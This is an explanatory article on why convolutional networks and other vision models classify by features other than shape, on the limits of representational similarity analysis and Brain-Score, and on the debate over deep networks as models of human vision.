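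Earlier researchers had argued that CNNs neglect shape because of the images they learn from. They had also shown that training on altered photographs could give a CNN a shape bias, a tendency to classify by shape when other features would also work. Malhotra and colleagues therefore repeated the tasks with a ResNet50 trained on such photographs. It used shape more than before, but when the other feature was the better predictor, it went back to classifying by that feature. The bias it had learned from the photographs did not carry over to the new categories, even when the researchers froze 49 of its 50 layers so that only the last could learn.

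The networks trained repeatedly on 2,000 images until they stopped improving, while people saw 300 training images. The authors accept that with much more practice some people might begin to use patch size. However, the CNN favoured the more predictive feature from the start of training, while people favoured shape, so the length of training alone does not explain the difference.

### Limited resources or a lifetime of experience?

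People may rely on shape in the laboratory out of habit, because it has been a good guide to what things are throughout their lives. Alternatively, using the other features may require too much memory and attention. To compare the two explanations, the team removed the shapes by placing the bars in random positions. One of the remaining features predicted the category perfectly, and ten people tried to learn each feature.

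People scored 98.7% when the feature was the colour of the whole figure and 52.4% when it was patch size, but they performed at about chance (20%) when it was the colour of one bar (21.5%) or the position of one patch (17.5%). The CNN learned all four features. In a further experiment, the researchers told people which feature to look for, showed them examples, tripled the viewing time and raised the pay, but people still performed at chance on the coloured bar and the single patch.

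A habit of using shape cannot easily explain these failures, because there was no shape to distract anyone. Limited memory explains them better. To work out which bar colour matters, a person has to remember five colours and compare them with those in earlier images of the same category, whereas the colour of the whole figure is only one thing to remember. The hint told people what kind of feature to look for, but they still had to learn which colour went with which category. A stricter test would tell them those pairings too. If they then succeeded, the difficulty would lie in learning the pairings rather than in seeing the colours.

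Memory limits alone do not explain why people ignored patch size when shape was also present, because they could partly learn patch size when it was the only feature. Either they preferred shape from the start, or shape was so much easier to learn that they never needed another feature.

Studies of children suggest that experience strengthens a preference for shape that begins very early. *Feature blindness* cites evidence that intensive teaching of new categories can create a shape bias in very young children. *Changes in Visual Object Recognition Precede the Shape Bias*, a 2012 article, likewise holds that experience with categories helps people build representations of how an object's main parts fit together. But responding to overall shape does not take a lifetime of practice, because infants already do it. *Perception of an object's global shape is best described by a model* (2022) reports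 that infants looked longer at an object whose "skeleton", the layout of its inner axes, differed from that of an object they had got used to, even when the rough arrangement of the parts stayed the same.

Learning to classify objects also did not make the CNNs in one study as sensitive as people to how an object's parts relate. A mug and a bucket both consist of a cylinder and a curved handle, and the handle's position helps to tell them apart. People are especially sensitive to such relations, perhaps because relations are so useful for telling categories apart that anyone who learns to classify objects will pick them up. Malhotra, Dujmović and colleagues tested this idea in *Human Shape Representations Are Not an Emergent Property of Learning to Classify* (2023), using CNNs that had learned to classify large sets of objects. The networks' internal representations did not show the sensitivity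 to changed relations that earlier experiments had found in people. The result does not rule out that other kinds of experience matter, such as handling objects, walking around them and watching them move.

Jarvers and Neumann (2024), in *Teaching deep networks to see shape*, looked for the cause in the networks. They used very simple images, such as wide and tall rectangles in different colours. Every standard network they tested, including newer designs, classified by colour or texture when shape would have worked equally well. Small CNNs could learn the same shapes almost perfectly when shape was the only cue. During training, a correction made for one red rectangle also changes the response to other red rectangles, which mostly belong to the same category. These corrections add up, and colour dominates before shape has much effect. When the researchers reduced this overlap, networks learned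 shape. Their explanation supports Malhotra and colleagues' view that the training images are not the whole cause, but it also suggests that a different learning method could reduce the problem.

### Newer models and line drawings

Malhotra's experiments used networks from the first half of the 2010s, such as AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet50. Many later systems are vision transformers, which compare patches from all over an image instead of sliding small filters across it as CNNs do. Veerabadran and colleagues measured a shape bias of 46.9% in a transformer and 41.7% in a CNN trained on the same data.

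A team led by Biyu He at New York University compared people with more than 200 networks of many designs, according to Südostschweiz's *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* (2026). The team altered 240 images from 48 everyday categories. Some became black silhouettes, and others showed only a texture, such as fur. A third kind filled the frame with many small copies of the object, which kept its details but destroyed its outline. No network reproduced the human pattern across all conditions, and the networks consistently did worse than people when only the silhouette was available.

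Other results cast doubt on the view, presented by Voss (2026) in *200 AI Models Share One Surprising Blind Spot*, that this gap is structural and not fixable. In a study described by Temple University (2025), children as young as three outperformed the best available vision models, but models with more visual experience than a person could ever have did better than the children. John (2025), in *AI Vision Models Can Mimic a Key Step*, reports that even simple networks can learn to join fragments of an edge into an outline. Suitable training can evidently close part of the gap, though people need far less of it.

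University of Auckland researchers gave clinical vision tests to the general-purpose chatbots ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, according to Inside Government's *Auckland researchers find blindspots in AI vision* (2026). The chatbots were excellent at recognising objects but poor at comparing line lengths or unfamiliar shapes. So a system can recognise objects very well and still lack the grasp of shape that people show when they view Malhotra's invented figures.

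In the 2026 interview with Frick, Malhotra said that infants who have never seen a drawing can recognise a line drawing of an elephant, while AI systems can do so only after training on line drawings. The claim about people is well supported. *Using drawings and deep neural networks to characterize the building blocks* (2025) describes the ability to match drawings to real things as appearing early in life and without special training.

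The part about AI is too absolute. In *Deep Neural Networks as a Computational Model for Human Shape Sensitivity* (2016), Kubilius, Bracci and Op de Beeck found that networks trained on photographs could predict people's judgements about shapes unlike anything in their training. In *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape* (2018), however, Baker, Lu and colleagues filled silhouettes with the texture of another object and found that shape had some influence on how a network classified man-made things but little or none for animals, so an elephant would be one of the harder cases.

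Newer systems handle drawings better, but they are a poor test of the claim. The 2025 study of drawings compared five networks with people's judgements of how similar line drawings are, and the closest match was a transformer trained on images with written descriptions. Large collections of captioned images usually include drawings, so this result does not show how well the transformer would do without them. A system from the University of Surrey and Stanford University approached human performance on sketches of whole scenes, but it had been trained on sketches, according to the University of Surrey's *Surrey researchers teach AI to spot what you're sketching*. A fair test would train a current model on photographs, with every drawing and cartoon removed, and then show it the elephant.

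## What similarity scores show about neural networks as models of vision

### How representational similarity analysis works

Malhotra's image experiments compare the answers that people and networks give. Many neuroscientists instead compare activity inside a brain with activity inside a network, but nobody knows which artificial unit should correspond to which neuron. Representational similarity analysis (RSA), which Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and others introduced in 2008, avoids this problem by checking whether pairs of stimuli that produce similar activity in one system also do so in the other.

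The example below has invented numbers but follows an idea in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis* (Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues, 2022). Imagine one system that responds only to how glossy an object is and another that responds only to how round it is. The researcher shows both systems the same objects and records their activity:

| | Balloon | Light bulb | Dog | Sheep |
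|---|---|---|---|---|
| System 1 (glossiness) | 8 | 9 | 2 | 1 |
| System 2 (roundness) | 10 | 9 | 2 | 3 |

The next step is to calculate, within each system, how much the response differs between the two objects in every pair. (In a real brain or network, each response is a long list of numbers, but the researcher still reduces each pair to one difference.)

| Pair | Difference in system 1 | Difference in system 2 |
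|---|---|---|
| Balloon, light bulb | 1 | 1 |
| Balloon, dog | 6 | 8 |
| Balloon, sheep | 7 | 7 |
| Light bulb, dog | 7 | 7 |
| Light bulb, sheep | 8 | 6 |
| Dog, sheep | 1 | 1 |

The RSA score is the correlation between the two columns. Calling the columns a and b, each of which has an average of 5, it is

$$r=\frac{\sum (a-5)(b-5)}{\sqrt{\sum (a-5)^2\,\sum (b-5)^2}}=\frac{46}{\sqrt{50\times 50}}=0.92$$

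The highest possible score is 1, so these systems look very similar, even though they respond to entirely different properties. The score is high because the glossy objects in this set are also the round ones. Replacing the balloon with a china dog (glossiness 9, roundness 2) and the sheep with a ball of wool (glossiness 2, roundness 9) lowers the score for the same two systems to −0.5. Dujmović and colleagues call the misleading similarity a "mimic effect" and the score's dependence on the choice of stimuli a "modulation effect".

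### Simulations with a planted clue

The team, which included Malhotra, produced both effects in simulations. The simplest used points on a plane. In one system, the similarity of two points depended on the straight-line distance between them. In the other, it depended on the angle between them as seen from the origin:

$$\kappa_1=e^{-\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert^2/2\sigma^2},\qquad \kappa_2=\frac{x_i\cdot x_j}{\lVert x_i\rVert\,\lVert x_j\rVert}$$

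The constant σ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. One dataset had clusters of points around (1, 8) and (8, 1), and the other had clusters around (1, 1) and (8, 8). The centres are about 9.9 apart in both datasets, so the first system separates the clusters in both. The second system separates them only in the first dataset, where κ₂ for the two centres is 16/65, or about 0.25. In the second dataset, both centres lie in the same direction from the origin, so κ₂ is 1, its maximum. The two systems therefore had a high RSA score on the first dataset and a low one on the second.

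The next simulation used the single-pixel method from Malhotra's 2020 study. The team trained a CNN on ordinary photographs in ten categories and measured how far apart the categories lay in its internal activity. They then added a pixel to every photograph, positioned so that categories far apart in the network's activity had pixels far apart in the image. A second CNN trained on these photographs classified them perfectly but performed near chance when the pixel was missing. On images with the pixel, its RSA score with the first CNN was still about as high as the score between two normally trained networks. The score was much lower when the pixels were arranged differently.

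The team then used recordings from two macaques' inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of the visual pathway that is important for recognising objects. A CNN that relied entirely on a small white patch matched the monkeys' brain activity as well as a CNN trained on natural photographs did. The monkeys had seen the images without patches, so they and the first CNN could not have been using the same feature.

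These two results are somewhat contrived, because the team chose the pixel positions to fit the system it was comparing. A further simulation placed the pixels without using brain data. It put the pixels for living things close together and far from those for objects, and among living things it put the pixels for faces closer to each other than to those for bodies. Networks that relied on these pixels matched activity in the human inferior temporal cortex as well as a normally trained network did. Randomly placed pixels gave lower scores. Real features could plausibly cluster in the same way, since cats and dogs resemble each other in colour and texture as well as shape.

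A high RSA score therefore does not establish that a network uses the same features as a brain. The simulations cannot show whether hidden clues produced the high scores in earlier studies, because the team planted these clues itself. The team acknowledges this in the preprint, but also calls the mistaken inference "not just possible but also probable". In the latest published version, the workshop paper *Inferring DNN-Brain Alignment Using Representational Similarity Analyses Can Be Problematic* (2024), Dujmovic, Bowers and colleagues urge researchers to alter images to remove such clues.

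Critics and users of RSA disagree partly about what a representation is. Kriegeskorte and his co-authors had already noted that two systems can distribute information over their neurons differently and still show the same pattern of differences. They consider this useful because it lets researchers study the information available to later brain areas without knowing which neurons carry it. Dujmović and colleagues accept that point but object that RSA also doesn't identify which property of the stimulus produces the pattern. Someone could reply that a representation is a pattern of similarities. A high score would then mean by definition that two systems have similar representations, but the score would still depend on the choice of images.

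RSA can also make similar systems look different. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) reports that two networks performing the same complex calculation can look less similar to each other than to a network performing a simple one. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (2026) identified symmetries in the stimuli as another source of error. *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (2026) concluded that standard measures cannot show whether two networks share the same circuits or merely produce the same overall output.

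### The argument of "Deep Problems"

Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision*, extended the criticism to the practice of ranking networks by how well they predict brain activity and behaviour. The best-known ranking is Brain-Score. To predict a neuron's response to an image x, its users fit a weighted sum of the activity of the network's units:

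$$\hat{y}(x)=b+\sum_k w_k\,a_k(x)$$

Here a_k(x) is the activity of unit k, and the fitting procedure chooses b and the weights w_k. The score depends on how well the formula predicts recordings that were not used in the fitting. Other benchmarks measure how well a network predicts people's mistakes. Brain-Score averages over all the images, even when the original experiment changed them systematically. One of its behavioural datasets contains 17 kinds of altered image, including line drawings, but the average does not show how each change affected a network.

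A network can predict brain activity accurately without sharing the brain's mechanism, just as a digital clock can perfectly predict the time on a mechanical one. In photographs, shape and texture usually go together, so a network that responds to fur may predict a neuron that responds to the shape of a cat. Networks may also score well because their activity varies in many independent ways, which gives the formula used to predict brain activity more signals to combine. Eric Elmoznino and Michael Bonner found in 2022 that such networks predicted brain activity better, even after accounting for differences in network size and training.

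The rankings were also unstable. Scores on Brain-Score's two benchmarks for the first visual area of the cortex correlated at only 0.42. One network ranked in the top ten on the first benchmark, with a score of 0.783, but outside the top 110 on the second, with 0.245. The benchmarks for the inferior temporal cortex relied on data from just three monkeys.

Bowers and colleagues then listed findings from psychology that networks had failed to reproduce. These are some of the clearest:

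| What people do | What networks did |
|---|---|
| See a cat when an image combines a cat's shape with an elephant's skin | One network answered "elephant" with 63.9% confidence, and "cat" was not in its top three |
| Recognise silhouettes mainly by overall shape | Networks coped better with rearranged parts than with a jagged outline, while people showed the opposite pattern |
| Find it harder to judge whether two lines are aligned when a square surrounds them, but easier again when more squares appear | Standard networks did not show the improvement |
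| Tell whether two shapes are the same, whatever kind of shape they are | Networks often failed on kinds of shape missing from their training |
| Judge how alike unfamiliar solid objects are | The best network predicted 64% of judgements (chance was 50%), and a rival statistical model predicted 87% |
| Struggle to memorise meaningless patterns | Networks learned to sort about a million images of random static into 1,000 arbitrary categories |

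The article concludes that networks explain "almost no" findings from psychology. An exact proportion can't be calculated from the list, because the authors chose the examples and many findings remained untested. But several of the failures concern basic features of human vision, and a good average score would not reveal them.

As a remedy, they propose changing one thing at a time. A researcher might show people and a network photographs and line drawings of the same objects under the same conditions. If only the network does worse on the drawings, it depends on colour or texture more than people do, and its designers know what to change. The authors borrow the idea of a "severe test", one that a false claim would probably fail, from the philosopher Deborah Mayo. In *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)*, Mayo (2026) endorsed this use of the idea but said she was not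 an expert in vision.

### Objections and replies

The journal published the article with commentaries and a response, *Clarifying status of DNNs as models of human vision* (Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023). Many commentators thought Bowers and colleagues wanted to abandon neural networks. In *Deep neural networks are not a single hypothesis but a language*, Golan, Taylor and colleagues (2023) objected that networks can express many different hypotheses, so the failure of some does not refute the whole approach. Bowers and colleagues replied that they had never called for abandoning it. The first of their four suggestions was to keep working with standard networks, change their design or training, and test them against psychological experiments. But the misunderstanding is not surprising, since their second suggestion was to abandon networks built for engineering purposes and design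 new ones around psychological findings.

Linsley and Serre (2023), in *Fixing the problems of deep neural networks will require better training data*, accepted that networks and people use different features but blamed this on the images and goals used in training. In their online game, ClickMe, players mark the parts of a picture that matter for recognising the object. For a picture of a hare, people marked almost only the head, while a vision transformer relied on background such as grass. Adding the players' choices to the training brought the networks' features closer to people's. Bowers and colleagues agreed that better training was worth pursuing and were trying it themselves. But they suspected that some abilities would need a new network design, because networks had failed to use the relations between an object's parts even after explicit training on them.

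In *Neither hype nor gloom do DNNs justice* (2023), Wichmann, Kornblith and Geirhos acknowledged a long list of failures but expected many to be temporary. They pointed out that networks used to rely on texture, and that some now have a shape bias similar to people's. They also argued that a good model must both predict and explain. Bowers and colleagues replied that controlled experiments also test predictions, and reveal which feature is responsible. They added that networks predict much less well on images unlike those used in training. Wichmann and colleagues are right that particular failures can be temporary, but a shape bias for familiar categories may not extend to new ones, as *Feature blindness* showed for one network.

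Several commentators argued that a model of vision must at least be able to process photographs. Bowers and colleagues called this ability a perk and said that models should be judged on whether they explain experimental results. Their example was JIM, a 1992 network that recognises only simple line drawings but accounts for people's sensitivity to how parts are arranged. Nobody knows whether its mechanism would work on cluttered photographs, and Brain-Score cannot help answer this because it can only test models that accept photographs.

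Bradley Love and Robert Mok cited an experiment that went beyond correlation. Love and a colleague had replaced the activity in one layer of a network with converted recordings from a brain that had seen the same image, and the network still recognised objects more often than chance. Bowers and colleagues replied that accuracy had fallen from about 80% to under 10% in one test and from about 58% to under 2% in another. They also argued that a conversion could link shape signals in the brain to texture signals in the network, so the test does not remove the original problem.

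They conceded some successes. One network trained without labels had reproduced human illusions about glossiness. Networks trained on photographs were also sensitive to many of the shape cues that stay the same from different viewpoints. This result surprised them until they replicated it.

### A toolbox for controlled tests

MindSet: Vision puts the article's advice into practice by providing images and code for testing networks on well-known psychological experiments. Valerio Biscione led the work, and Malhotra is a co-author. In a comment on Mayo's 2026 post, Bowers wrote that two machine-learning conferences had rejected the toolbox, NeurIPS twice and ICLR once. One reviewer complained that the tests did not show how to improve the networks. Bowers sees this as part of a bias against studies that find differences between networks and people. The rejections are weak evidence of such a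 bias, since Bowers is himself a co-author of the toolbox. He also reported, as a sign of change, that a Brain-Score competition had invited researchers to design tests that make networks fail.

The same comment gives an example from outside vision. Centaur, a language model trained to predict human behaviour, had outperformed psychologists' models in 159 of 160 experiments. But when Bowers and other colleagues changed the materials in a memory test, it often recalled 256 digits correctly, while people manage about seven.

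### Do better networks resemble the brain more?

For several years after 2012, networks that recognised objects better also predicted brain activity better. Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, found that this trend had reversed. On the Brain-Score benchmark, networks improved as models of the macaque inferior temporal cortex as their accuracy on ImageNet, a standard photograph collection, rose to about 70%. Networks at that level explained about half the variation in the neurons' responses, and more accurate networks explained less.

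The team found the same reversal in recordings from monkeys looking at different parts of natural scenes. Of the hundreds of networks tested, 111 recognised objects about as accurately as people, and four did better. One of those four, EVA-02 from 2023, predicted the recordings no better than a network from 2019. The third comparison used the ClickMe data, and again the most accurate networks relied on features less like the ones people chose.

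This supports Bowers and Malhotra's view that a system can recognise objects very well without working as the brain does. But two of the three comparisons use the kind of prediction score they distrust. If such a score can rise for reasons unrelated to how a network works, those reasons could also make it fall. The same paper strengthens Linsley and Serre's case for better training, because networks trained on the ClickMe data became better at predicting the monkeys' neural responses, although the players' choices had not directly taught them to do so.

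Newer designs may also differ in how well they match the brain. Baghel, Dwivedi and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision Model See Like the Brain?*, used six CNNs and two vision transformers to predict electrical activity recorded from the scalps of ten people as they viewed 200 photographs. The early layers of both types predicted it about equally well. The CNNs' predictions became much worse in deeper layers, but the transformers' did not. One of the CNNs, CORnet-S, has layers named after brain areas, and the last of these predicted the activity as poorly as the other CNNs' deep layers.

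Baghel and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the transformers' design, which keeps separate information about each patch of the image. But they tested only two transformers, and a 2024 study by Colin Conwell and others found that the two types of network matched brain scans about equally well when their training was the same. That study compared only the best layer of each network, so it could have missed a difference in the deeper layers. Neither study shows which features produce the match, which would require altering the images.

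### New combinations of familiar properties

A disentangled representation can mislead in much the same way as a high similarity score. It encodes properties such as shape and position separately, but a network that has one may still fail to combine those properties in new ways. In 2021 Milton Montero, Malhotra and others tested this with networks that redraw images. In one test, the training images showed squares everywhere except on the right, and other shapes in every position. The networks could not redraw a square on the right.

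Networks with disentangled representations did no better than the others, even when the researchers supplied the separated properties themselves. Bowers and colleagues cite another team's similar results with different networks and training methods. In 2022 Montero and colleagues found that both the encoder, which turns the image into a code, and the decoder, which turns the code back into an image, contributed to the failure, so a better decoder alone would not solve the problem. They also found that some earlier studies that reported success had not tested truly new combinations.

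"Deep Problems" noted that networks that first divide an image into objects had not yet been given these harder tests. In Montero, Bowers and Malhotra's 2024 study, such networks did much better than a standard one on new combinations of shape and colour. Wichmann and colleagues had predicted this kind of progress. The improvement came from changing the network's design rather than from better training images, so it also supports Bowers and Malhotra's suspicion that training alone will not be enough.
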